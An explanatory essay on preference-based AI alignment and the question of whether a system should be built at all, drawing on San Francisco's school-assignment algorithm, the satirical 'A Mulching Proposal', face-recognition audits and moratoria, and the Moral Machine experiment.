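# Preference Alignment and the Question of Whether an AI System Should Be Built

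## Preference alignment and the question of whether a task should exist

Preference alignment means fitting an AI system's behaviour to preferences collected from users, raters or other stakeholders, including anyone who runs the system or is affected by it. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train chatbots. People compare the chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people favour, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the second model rates highly. Surveys and design workshops also collect preferences, but more slowly. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, that most AI systems in wide use are built on the assumption that a system which behaves as people prefer will also behave in line with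 their values.

Much of the criticism of preference alignment concerns whether preferences are a good guide to values. Another criticism concerns what people are asked to judge. Someone who compares two versions of a system supplies evidence about which is better, but the comparison gives them no way to say whether either should be built. Critics charge that completing it can still make the whole project look approved.

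### School places in San Francisco

In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) studied an everyday example, the assignment of places in San Francisco's public schools. From 2011, families could rank any of the district's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm matched children to schools to satisfy those rankings as far as space allowed. The algorithm used no machine learning, but it was an unusually pure example of a preference-based system.

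One question about such a system is how it should assign places, for example whether children from neighbourhoods with poor schools should come ahead of children who live next door to a good one. In 2014 Matt Kasman, then a doctoral candidate, simulated a change in the order of priorities and showed that it would work against equal access, and the district rejected the change. A separate question is whether an algorithm that uses family rankings should assign school places at all. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council objected that the system pushed children out of their own communities in search of a good school. The council wanted strong programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, with places protected for local pupils. Parents could not express that demand by ranking the existing schools, and for many parents the ranking was their only contact with the enrolment system.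 Robertson and Salehi point out that the schools would have stayed heavily segregated by race and income even if every child had received a first choice. In 2018 the district voted to stop using the system and redesign it.

A system's task is what its deployer uses it to do, in this case assigning pupils to schools. Its purpose is why the deployer wants that done, in this case to achieve fair access to education and mixed classrooms. A deployer with a good purpose can choose the task badly, and a system can perform its task very well while serving a bad purpose. The no-build option is the choice not to build or deploy a system, including whatever would happen instead. The definition includes the alternative because children need a school whether or not an algorithm assigns them one. Assignment by home address, the usual American method, reproduces neighbourhood segregation in the classroom.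 Refusing a system is therefore not always the cautious choice. Chappidi and Singh (2026) take the same view in *To Build or Not to Build?*. They call it non-development when an organisation decides against building a proposed system and abandonment when it stops building or using one, and they treat abandonment as neither good nor bad in itself.

### How a process comes to ratify a purpose

Ratification occurs when a process makes a purpose seem approved without examining it. This can happen in three ways, and all three can occur in a single project.

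The simplest way to avoid the question of whether a system should be built is to leave refusal off the list of possible answers. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) examined 80 research articles that reported involving stakeholders in designing an AI system. In none of the 80 projects could stakeholders rule out AI as the solution. All 80 involved them in shaping the user interface, and 8 involved them with the aim of shaping the system's scope and purpose. The selection of articles may partly explain the zero, since the search was for articles about designing AI, and a project in which a community rejected the system would seldom have produced one. It is harder to explain in this way why only 8 projects involved stakeholders in shaping scope and purpose.

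A more recent count appears to point in the opposite direction. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and found participation in problem formulation, the stage at which a project decides what problem to solve, in 85 of them. But Mushkani included only projects whose public documents showed a way for stakeholders to influence decisions, and warns that the counts describe the catalogue, not the field. The two findings are also compatible, since people may help define the problem without having the power to decide against using AI.

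Researchers who collect preferences can also ask whether a system should exist. The survey in *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) presented people with possible uses of AI and asked whether "a technology like this should be developed", and then what would change their minds. Leaving the question out loses information and may also influence people's views. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of research on how the framing and order of questions alter the preferences people report, and conclude that asking for a preference helps to form it. If that holds for AI consultations, people who are only asked to compare versions of a system may come to take its existence for granted. This is an extrapolation, as the experiments Kanwal and Tran cite were about topics such as medical treatments and survey wording.

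An agency can also hold workshops on a system's design and later cite them in its reports as evidence that the public supports the project. Mushkani records a common complaint among researchers that communities end up supplying "data or legitimacy without meaningful decision influence". Presenting such weak or extractive consultation as a real share in decisions is usually called participation washing. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, discusses a similar problem in social media, where companies have written rulebooks, set up appeals and, in Meta's case, created a court-like Oversight Board to review decisions about users' posts. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make moderation less arbitrary. They can legitimate how a company uses its power over speech, but they cannot show why the company should hold that power. Similarly, people who helped to improve a risk score have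 said something about its design, but very little about whether officials should be scoring anyone. Approval of the design can easily turn into approval of the project because legitimacy, in Abiri's sense, is a belief among the governed that power is rightful, and a well-run process on a narrow question may well produce belief about a wider one.

By the time somebody asks whether a system should exist, an organisation may have spent years and money on it, including on consultation. This can produce the sunk-cost effect, a tendency to carry on with something because one has already put money, effort or time into it. The standard example, repeated in *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions*, is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which went ahead even though costs overran early and commercial success looked doubtful. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects*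 pooled 20 experiments and found a large effect, stronger for information technology than for other projects. *Rethinking Project Escalation* (Berente, Salge and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed 15 published cases of real large information systems in trouble and found that decision-makers used different justifications at different stages to legitimise keeping a project going. Records of stakeholder consultation could easily become another such justification, used to ratify the decision to continue.

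The cause of this behaviour is less certain. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* found support for self-justification as a cause, but none for the wish to avoid regret. Although past spending tends to keep an organisation committed to a project, future costs may persuade it to stop. Chappidi and Singh asked practitioners about AI projects that their organisations had abandoned or, in the practitioners' view, should have abandoned, and resource constraints were a factor in 9 of the 17 cases.

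Chappidi and Singh also found that in 77 of 91 publicly documented cases, the system was abandoned only after deployment. These cases came from a database of AI incidents, which mostly records systems already in use, so the proportion is weak evidence about AI projects in general. Many of the cases in their survey ended earlier, out of public view.

None of these routes requires bad faith, so ratification differs from ethics washing, a charge familiar from disputes over Europe's AI guidelines. Ethics washing means using ethical language or procedures to deflect criticism or regulation without changing what one does. Suppose instead that a designer who wants a fairer system runs a workshop on fairness, an official truthfully reports that the workshop took place, and a minister reads the report as a sign of public support. Everyone has been honest, but the system's purpose has gone unexamined.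 The two charges therefore call for different evidence. A critic who alleges ethics washing has to show that somebody was deflecting criticism, while a critic who alleges ratification only has to show what participants were asked and how people later interpreted their answers.

### Norms for a role, and who chose the role

The fullest critique of preference alignment comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call the dominant view "preferentist" and break it into four theses:

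- People act, more or less, so as to satisfy their preferences as fully as possible, and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, can represent those preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to that standard.
- Alignment with one person means acting to satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- Alignment with many people means doing the same for their preferences in aggregate.

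These are a cluster of views rather than a single theory, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

The last thesis has a mathematical argument behind it, due to the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person, and the AI system too, obeys the usual axioms of expected utility, that all the people share the same beliefs, and that the system prefers x to y whenever everybody does. Then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of everyone's utilities:

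U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where the weights w do not depend on the outcome x. Nothing in this formula keeps refusal out. If "build nothing" is one of the outcomes, the sum may rank it first. Refusal disappears earlier, when somebody draws up the list of outcomes on which people may express a preference. Preferentism as a theory is thus innocent of the charge of ratification, though the practice of it may not be.

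Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the theory on other grounds. They argue that preferences change over time, that people cannot always compare their options, and that preferences are based on values and reasons. They also draw a distinction that bears directly on ratification. A rater in RLHF usually judges whether an answer is good of its kind, for example whether it is helpful or truthful, and not whether the answer, let alone the chatbot, is good all things considered. They imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that can produce copyrighted short stories. That result would show what people would enjoy, but not whether anyone ought to offer it to them.

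Their alternative is to align a system with norms that suit its social role and that all the relevant stakeholders negotiate and agree on. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general-purpose assistant should respect its user's autonomy, admit when it does not know what the user wants, and perhaps refuse requests to harm someone.

This alternative largely takes the AI system's role as given. The norms for a good fraud investigator would require a scoring system to be accurate and even-handed, but they would not settle whether a city should score welfare applicants. Similarly, an assistant that refuses a harmful request continues to serve as an assistant. Still, the proposal leaves more room than simple preference matching for asking whether a system should exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that designers can justify to each stakeholder on grounds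 that none could reasonably reject, and a person with good reason to reject every standard under which a system might operate has good reason to reject the system. They also note that developers are free not to attempt an all-purpose personal assistant, and end by calling for work on "scoping and defining AI's social roles".

When people disagree about a system that has little effect on outsiders, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see no great loss in each party running its own, so disagreement leads to more systems rather than fewer. If the effects on others are serious, they hope the parties will negotiate at least minimal safety standards. They also allow designers to use norms to which people would hypothetically agree, which avoids much negotiation. But designers can then assume consent that nobody gave, so the approach can accommodate a refusal without ensuring that anyone has the chance to refuse.

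In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) borrows an economic model in which a principal delegates work to an agent. LaCroix argues that the proper question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. A system can perform almost perfectly, and openly, and still serve one group to another's detriment. LaCroix wants institutions in which affected communities can contest how a system works, and counts those communities among the principals. But this definition of alignment starts from a delegated task, and the people the system affects usually haven't delegated anything.

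### The case for a division of labour

Defenders of ordinary practice can reasonably reply that engineers should make systems do what the people in charge ask, and that law and politics should decide what to ask. If unelected engineers refuse to build what a parliament has lawfully chosen, they put a private judgement in place of a public one, and if they did so regularly, technology companies would have even more say over public life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves fear a "tyranny of creator values", and Abiri wants the rules for AI made in forums whose authority the public already recognises. Society also needs reliable systems whatever purposes it chooses, so work on reliability can go ahead before those purposes are settled.

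On this view, even the lack of a no-build option can be proper. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, interviewed public-sector researchers and practitioners who explained that legislation had mandated AI risk-assessment tools. Stakeholders could therefore discuss how to deploy the tools, but not whether to. Delgado and colleagues regard this as a constraint on participation. A defender would answer that the legislature had already decided to use the tools, and that a workshop should not be able to overturn a statute.

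The defence is sound where somebody has made the political decision about a system's purpose, but it is often hard to find out who. Most of the practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey knew of no specific process in their organisations for deciding whether to abandon a system. Where no law addresses a particular use of AI, attributing the choice of purpose to politics amounts to saying that nobody made it. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026), which deals with AI projects for social good, argues that affected people should have a role in deciding whether a system should exist, before the main design choices are fixed.

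A deeper objection is that the technical problem of aligning an AI with a set of values cannot be fully separated from the governance problem of choosing those values. Grietzer (2024), in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, calls the assumption that they are fully separable "content indifference". Grietzer grants that someone might one day find a method that works equally well for any goal, but argues it is just as plausible that a goal that comes easily to one training method will be unnatural for another. Ratings of single answers, for example, suit a goal such as politeness, which a rater can see on the page. They are much less suited to keeping eligible people from giving up on their welfare claims, because success at that shows only over months and across thousands of cases. If Grietzer is right, engineers who choose a training method also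 make some goals easier to achieve and others harder. Grietzer adds that markets, bureaucracies and reputations shape which systems people build, so a system under perfect technical control may still amplify existing harms.

The argument is conceptual. Grietzer describes no project in which the training method settled the purpose, and says that the model of alignment being criticised has already lost ground among technical researchers. The argument also doesn't imply that engineers should have a veto. The division of labour remains defensible as a view about who has the authority to choose purposes, but it looks weaker as a claim that technical work doesn't affect the choice. Its defenders should also accept that if purposes belong to law and politics, nobody may cite consultation with an engineering team as approval of the purpose, because by the defenders' own account the team had no authority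 to decide it.

### Four questions

We can mostly determine from the record whether a particular process ratified a purpose. Four questions help establish the facts, and the San Francisco schools illustrate how to use them.

1. **Was "do not build" an option?** On the families' ranking form it was not. The school district did have it, and used it in 2018.
2. **Could that answer bind?** An adviser may be free to recommend refusal while the organisation is free to ignore the advice. The parent council could only make demands, whereas the district's vote settled the matter.
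3. **Was the process cited in the project's favour?** Without this step a narrow consultation is merely narrow. Robertson and Salehi say that giving so much weight to preferences created "only a facade of democracy". That is their own verdict on how the rankings functioned, and they report no occasion on which the district presented the lists as consent.
4. **What happened?** San Francisco dropped its algorithm and set about designing a replacement. An outcome proves little taken alone, since an organisation may stop for lack of money and a system that survives may deserve to. Nor is it always final: Chappidi and Singh found that suspended systems often came back, in another city, under a new board or with one feature removed.

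## The mulching paper: a fair audit of a murderous system

Auditing an algorithm usually means testing whether it treats different groups alike, whether people can challenge its decisions and whether they can find out how it reaches them. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) describes a system that kills people and does very well in such an audit. The paper is a satire, and its title recalls *A Modest Proposal*, Jonathan Swift's pamphlet about eating children.

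The paper's invented company, Logan-Nolan Industries, renders old people into a nutrient slurry and sells it as substitutes for butter, bananas and hash browns. At first the company relied on volunteers, whose families it paid, but too few came forward, so it built an algorithm that estimates from social media and communications data how many social ties a person has. Image-recognition software then searches photographs of the least connected people for those who look over 60, and drones fetch the people it finds. Focus groups reacted badly to the plan, so the company called in researchers to calm the public. The researchers apply a framework called Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, and repair the system under each heading.

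### The three repairs

The researchers take fairness to mean that the algorithm should not be biased by race or gender. They test it on 900 photographs of employees and their relatives, who have "consented" through employment contracts, and compare 30 groups. The algorithm selects 44.6% of white cisgender men (men who are not transgender) but only 0.7% of non-binary Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The company's engineers are eager to fix this, and they add photographs and data from 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour. Some of the invented results are:

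| Group | Selected before repair | Selected after repair |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| White cisgender women | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| Latino cisgender men | 16.9% | 56.9% |
| White non-binary people | 1.1% | 41.2% |
| Hawaiian and Pacific Islander non-binary people | 0.7% | 47.0% |
| Average of all 30 groups, ignoring their sizes | 9.0% | 49.6% |

The repair reduced the ratio between the highest and lowest selection rates from 64 to about 1.4, but it made no group safer. The rate for white cisgender men stayed the same, and every other group's rate rose to near that level or above it. Equal rates did not require this increase, since closing the plant would have made every group's rate zero. But they are also compatible with running the plant at five times the volume, and the client wanted to expand.

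The original system gave people no way to complain. Under the new procedure, the drone tells its targets that they have been selected and gives them ten seconds to object. Anyone who objects speaks to a human operator, known as a "death doula", who can overrule the algorithm. After a death, the company sends friends and relatives the serial numbers of any food that contains the deceased, and they have 30 days to appeal. If they win, the company supplies another old person of equal or greater quality at a discount.

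For transparency, the drone also lists the variables behind the decision, such as the number of Facebook friends and birthday cards from relatives, with the person's score on each. People who narrowly escape selection receive the same information by post. The company waives its right to sue outside auditors and opens a website where the public can upload photographs of themselves and experiment with the model. The uploads also provide more data. Signs warn that drones are present, and the researchers count these signs as a way of obtaining consent.

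People can use these procedures to complain that the algorithm chose the wrong person, but not that it should choose no one. The fairness test is similarly limited. It is meant to check whether false positives, people wrongly classed as old and friendless, fall evenly across groups. That definition implies that the company may rightly mulch anyone classed correctly. When Joan, a woman in the user tests, says there ought to be an investigation, the researchers print her comment as user feedback.

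The four questions are easy to answer for an invented case. The public has in effect refused twice, by not volunteering and by disliking the plan in focus groups, but nobody offers refusal as an option and the scheme goes ahead. An objection can be binding if the operator accepts it, but only for the person who objects. Executives welcome the free advertising from letters sent to people who were not selected. The researchers close by assuring readers that they have done everything a data ethicist would ask for.

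### The argument, step by step

Keyes and colleagues make the serious point themselves, disguised as an objection from uneasy readers. The audit treats every moral problem as a fault of implementation and ignores "whether murdering the elderly might be morally obscene in principle". As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

1. Tests of fairness, accountability and transparency examine how a system carries out its task.
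2. A system can pass every such test although its task is wrong in principle, as killing people for food is.
3. If a system that should not exist can pass a set of tests, then passing them does not establish that a system should exist.
4. Therefore, passing tests of fairness, accountability and transparency does not establish that a system should exist.

The argument is valid even though the example is fictional, because one possible counterexample is enough. A defender of audits would do best to attack the second premise. Ten seconds is far too short for real accountability, and a warning sign is not consent. Even the repaired selection rates are not very equal. *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) describes the four-fifths rule that US regulators apply to hiring, under which a selection rate for one protected group below 80% of another's is strong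 evidence of unlawful discrimination. After the repair, the group most likely to escape has a 58.8% chance and the group least likely to escape has a 43.1% chance, a ratio of 73%.

But a more diligent auditor could fix all of this. Suppose the company makes the rates exactly equal and gives everyone a year to appeal, with a lawyer, before an independent tribunal. If the tribunal can decide only whether the appellant is really old and friendless, the programme is still murder. Letting the tribunal shut the programme down as well would make the company properly accountable, but the tribunal would then be judging the programme's purpose, not just its implementation. In either case, the second premise still holds.

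The argument is less helpful for deciding which systems are wrong in principle. Everyone agrees that mulching is wrong, but people disagree about real systems, such as the welfare-fraud model that Amsterdam repaired in the same kinds of ways. The argument shows only that good audit results cannot end that disagreement.

*The Seductive Diversion of 'Solving' Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 article by Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, makes the related charge that work on bias draws attention away from larger questions. Abebe and colleagues cite Powles and Nissenbaum among critics who think that justice requires dealing with the social, economic and political roots of a problem, and that adjusting an algorithm merely optimises around those roots. Whether fairness work diverts attention in this way is an empirical question, and a satire cannot settle it because its invented researchers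 are not evidence of what real researchers neglect.

*Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (Greene, Hoffmann and Stark, 2019), which Keyes and colleagues cite, provides some evidence. It analysed seven prominent statements of AI ethics from December 2015 to May 2018. Some came from companies or company-backed bodies, such as the Partnership on AI, and others from academics and human rights groups. The statements covered design much more closely than business decisions, and none offered "not building" as an alternative. The Toronto Declaration, drafted largely by human rights organisations, came closest. It said that companies "should consider not deploying" a system if the risk of discrimination or other rights violations was too high or impossible to reduce. The Partnership on AI did oppose technologies that would violate human rights or international conventions, which is a limit on purposes,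 though a distant one.

Seven documents are a small and now old sample, but the omission was evidently not limited to corporations. Greene and colleagues also found that the statements treated wide consultation, mostly of experts, as a source of legitimacy without committing to what should follow from it. Without that commitment, consultation can easily become ratification of a decision already made.

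### Necessary but not sufficient

Auditors may well reply that a decent system has to be fair, but that they never said fairness was enough. Abebe and colleagues defend a careful version of this view. They regard audits and formal definitions of fairness as diagnostic tools that can measure a problem without curing it and that do not excuse anyone from examining the system critically.

This reply is correct. It disputes the satire's picture of auditors and is consistent with the argument's conclusion. The researchers in *A Mulching Proposal* say that an ethical system must be fair, accountable and transparent, then add that once these conditions hold "we can rest easy". The satire depends on their treating necessary conditions as sufficient, and it only works as criticism if real people make the same mistake. Abebe and colleagues give the example of the four-fifths rule, which began as a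 guideline for detecting discrimination but has become a target for practitioners who enforce it strictly and sometimes fail to consider other forms of bias.

The invented figures also cast some doubt on "necessary", which suggests that making a system fairer brings it closer to being acceptable. When a system's task harms the people it selects, making the system fairer can mean harming more people. Critics have said something similar about face recognition. Greene and colleagues recount that Microsoft promoted its efforts to make the technology work well across skin tones after research showed that it worked poorly on people of colour. The technologist Nabil Hassein had already asked, in 2017, whose interests would be served by systems "capable of reliably identifying Black people". The sociologist Alondra Nelson warned against confusing inclusion in surveillance systems with justice and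 equality.

### Gender Shades and the police moratoria

Face recognition is also the best example for a different reply, that audits can help stop a product. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru audited commercial software that classifies the gender of a face in a photograph, a different task from identifying the person. Several systems performed significantly worse on women and on people with darker skin. According to Silk's *Correcting Bias in A.I.* (2022), Microsoft's algorithm failed on 1 in 5 darker-skinned women and 1 in 17 darker-skinned men.

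Microsoft and IBM first responded by repairing their products, and reported that their software had become more accurate across gender and race. But Abebe and colleagues also say that further research and advocacy led governments to question, limit or prohibit face recognition in several settings. Then, within a few days in June 2020, IBM said it would stop selling the technology, Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition service for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to US police until there was federal regulation.

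It is hard to tell how much the audit contributed. The announcements came two years after it, amid protests over police killings of Black people, and Reuters' *Microsoft bans face-recognition sales to police as Big Tech take a stand* (2020) reported Microsoft's decision in that context. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports said that the companies "got dragged kicking and screaming to this moment". The audit had given critics evidence and probably strengthened the protesters' case, but the companies had responded to it by improving their software. They withdrew only when many people were objecting to what the police did. Even then, Amazon said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2020) that it hoped its pause would give Congress time to write appropriate rules. The digital-rights group EFF complained that Amazon still believed police could use face surveillance safely with enough rules.

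The second reply is therefore right, but limited. A failed audit can be a good reason to stop using a system, even though a passed audit is not a sufficient reason to have the system. But an objection based on error rates no longer applies once somebody fixes the errors, whereas Hassein's objection grows stronger as the software improves.

Amazon's one-year pause is now in its seventh year. The service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, updated in May 2026, still bar police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations but let them use it to look for missing persons. The ban is narrow. When the FBI confirmed that it was using Rekognition, Amazon replied that the moratorium had only ever covered police forces conducting criminal investigations, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. A former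 employee's lawsuit alleges sales to British law enforcement, but Amazon says it has kept its promise, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* (2024).

The police moratorium does not cover military use. In November 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarised a *Guardian* investigation alleging that the Israeli army had uploaded the photographs early in the Gaza war to use Rekognition. Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what customers run on its cloud.

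Microsoft still bars US police from using its face recognition until there is strong regulation grounded in human rights, and new customers must confirm that they will not use it on behalf of a US police department. It also forbids police worldwide from using the technology to identify people in real time with body-worn or dashboard cameras.

Police can buy from other suppliers, several of which kept selling after the 2020 pledges, as *Tech Giants Face Off With Police* (2020) noted. In August 2026, *EFF and Civil Society Groups Call on Nottinghamshire Police to Halt Live Face Recognition* (Collings, 2026) described an appeal by EFF and seven other groups against a British force's planned roll-out. The following month, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* (Kimery, 2026) reported on a proposal to require explicit authorisation from Congress for federal biometric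 systems. That would make refusal the default, and officials would have to win approval for a system to exist before discussing how well it worked.

Microsoft has meanwhile largely given up the task that *Gender Shades* tested. *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* announced in 2022 that the company would retire the features that predicted gender, age and emotion from faces, and it now reserves them for a few accessibility tools. Microsoft had already reported making its gender classifier more accurate. It now says it restricts these features because general use could expose people to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. Better accuracy might reduce some of the discrimination, but it would not make inferring people's gender from their faces any more reasonable.

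## The Moral Machine and language-model training: what forced choices leave out

An audit tests how a system behaves. Designers can also ask the public how it should behave, but what they learn depends on which answers they allow. In the Moral Machine, an online game that researchers launched in June 2016, millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Players could choose between two groups of victims, but they had no way to ask the car to ignore the victims' age and sex, or to object to cars making such choices. Companies that train chatbots often similarly ask which of two answers is better, and a little algebra is enough to identify the information this question leaves out.

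### Thirteen crashes at a time

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported on 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. In one dilemma, a self-driving car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy riding in it. The player reads the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and clicks on one of the two outcomes.

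Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 were divided equally among six attributes of the victims: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. Every dilemma also varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because so much changed at once, the researchers could not tell from a single choice why the player made it. They therefore used conjoint analysis, a statistical technique for estimating the effect of each attribute from the whole set of choices.

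Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones, so they spared the young about three times in four. They also favoured women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people, though less strongly. Nearly half a million players filled in a survey about themselves, and the demographic groups differed only in the strength of their preferences. Both men and women preferred to spare women, for example. Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 of them into three clusters, and found a much weaker preference for the young in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in a "Southern" one made up largely of Latin American countries.

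Awad and colleagues were careful about how others should use these results. The players had selected themselves, so they may not represent their countries, and the car in the game knows for certain who everybody is and who will die. The researchers wrote that policymakers should know what the public prefers but need not follow it. But they took for granted that cars would soon be deciding who lives and who dies, and said people should first have a "global conversation" and tell companies and policymakers what they prefer. This assumption was partly reasonable. A car in an unavoidable crash will hit somebody whatever its programmers intended, and even in ordinary traffic it has to divide risk between road users. But it does not have to sort those people by age or status, because programmers can leave such features out.

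### From votes to a decision rule

Three members of the Moral Machine team then worked with computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University on a way to use the votes. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, took 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 players, about 14 each, and turned them into a rule that a car could apply to a new dilemma. Ethicists have never agreed on the right principles for such cases, they argued, but a machine can still decide by aggregating people's opinions. Their procedure has four steps:

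1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. A list of features describes each outcome, such as how many people die and how old they are.
2. An algorithm learns a model of each voter. The model gives every possible outcome a utility, which is a weighted sum of the features plus some random variation, and so it can predict the voter's choice in a dilemma that the voter never saw.
3. The algorithm combines the individual models into a single model of society's preferences.
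4. When a car meets a dilemma, it uses the combined model to work out how voters would rank the available outcomes, and a voting rule picks the winner.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule, on which experts have long disagreed, hardly matters in the last step. The outcome with the highest average utility is a winner under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike, and never makes an outcome lose because it moved up in somebody's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions. The car therefore only has to calculate the average utility of each outcome and choose the highest.

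The rule always picks a winner, however terrible the outcomes are. Noothigattu and colleagues describe the winner as what society views as "the least catastrophic among the grim options". They would apply the rule only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not settle the matter, and they tested it on the voting data rather than in a car. These limits are sensible, but the rule can choose only between the outcomes of a particular crash, so it cannot select a policy such as "ignore everyone's age".

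The Moral Machine website was originally meant to help researchers understand how people make these decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues explain that their work began when they realised the same data could also be used to automate the decisions, and *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) draws attention to this change of use. The change comes close to ratification, because the players' choices between victims were used to support a proposal they were never asked about, that cars should settle such cases by vote. But Noothigattu and colleagues use the votes as data for building the rule, not as evidence that the public wants it, so they do not claim that the players consented to it.

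### When people may choose equality

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the Moral Machine game itself had produced the apparent wish for unequal treatment. Asking whether a car should kill men or women assumes that it will distinguish between them. Their main study surveyed 2,352 people in samples that roughly matched the US and UK populations. It asked about one attribute at a time and randomly assigned participants to one of two versions. The first offered only two unequal answers, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The second also let participants answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

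When participants had only two answers to choose from, the results closely matched those of the Moral Machine, and 87.7% chose to save women rather than men. When they could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. Both results can be true of the same population because someone who thinks that sex should not count may still lean slightly towards saving women, and a forced choice records only this leaning.

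The equality option might have been popular only because it did not mention killing. In a second study, with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%). The exception was obedience to the law, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed it.

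In their reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine team accepted that players had no way to state a preference for equality. But they argued that every dilemma varied at least two attributes, so players who thought age irrelevant could have decided on other grounds. If millions had done so, age would have come out as unimportant. They also objected to the wording of the equality option, which they said could just as accurately have read that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". On half of the questions, support for equality had already fallen by at least 16 percentage points between the first wording and the second.

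The reply also included unpublished data from 585,531 players who, after their 13 dilemmas, had moved sliders to show how much each attribute should matter. The midpoint of a slider meant equality, and it was the most common answer for gender, fitness and social status. In the dilemmas, though, the same players had favoured high-status characters, and the team conceded that players would probably be unhappy if a car acted on that bias. For age, however, the sliders leaned clearly towards saving the young.

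The remaining dispute is mainly about age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants had chosen equality. Both measurements have flaws. Each slider started roughly where the player's earlier choices implied it should be, which may have kept some answers close to those choices. Bigman and Gray's option used the word "equally", which is hard to reject. But for gender, fitness and status, both teams found that equality was the most common answer once people could give it. Bigman and Gray also argue that if the game had made players choose between black and white victims, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars.

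Treating people equally is still a rule for how the car should decide. In Bigman and Gray's last study, 993 people chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One was programmed to consider only features of the situation, such as the number of victims, and the other to consider personal features as well. The car that ignored personal features was chosen by 89.9%. Bigman and Gray report no option for people who wanted neither car on the road, though some participants might well have chosen it. In *Machine Morality*, an article in the University of North Carolina's *Endeavors*, Bigman argues that people do not want machines to make moral decisions at all, because machines lack a "complete mind".

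### The German commission

In 2016 Germany's federal transport minister appointed an ethics commission to consider the wider question. It was led by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, and its members included legal scholars, philosophers, a bishop, the heads of a motorists' club and a consumer federation, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules and appeared more than a year before the Moral Machine results.

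Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age, gender or physical or mental constitution, when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission reconciled the two by considering when the decision is made. Sacrificing an identifiable person to save others treats that person as a mere instrument. A program that reduces everybody's risk equally, before anyone knows who the victims will be, is in everyone's interest, and the commission compared it to vaccination. Its members could not fully agree on cases where several people are already in imminent danger.

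Four of the Moral Machine's nine attributes are personal features of this kind. Awad and colleagues noted that rule 9 "clearly clashes" with the strong preference for sparing the young. They did not argue that the rule should give way, but they predicted a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. Bigman and Gray's results give some reason to doubt that prediction, at least if the public has heard the case for equal treatment. A legal ban would also limit Noothigattu and colleagues' system, since they give the law priority over the votes.

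The German Ethics Commission also asked whether automated cars should be licensed at all, and concluded that licensing is justifiable only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers. Under this test, not building the cars is a real option, with human driving as the alternative. By the same reasoning, the commission thought introducing them might even be an ethical duty. It also doubted that machines should settle true dilemmas, because a decision between one human life and another depends on the actual situation, and no program could make that decision in a way that is beyond ethical question. It said engineers should design the cars so that such situations do not arise.

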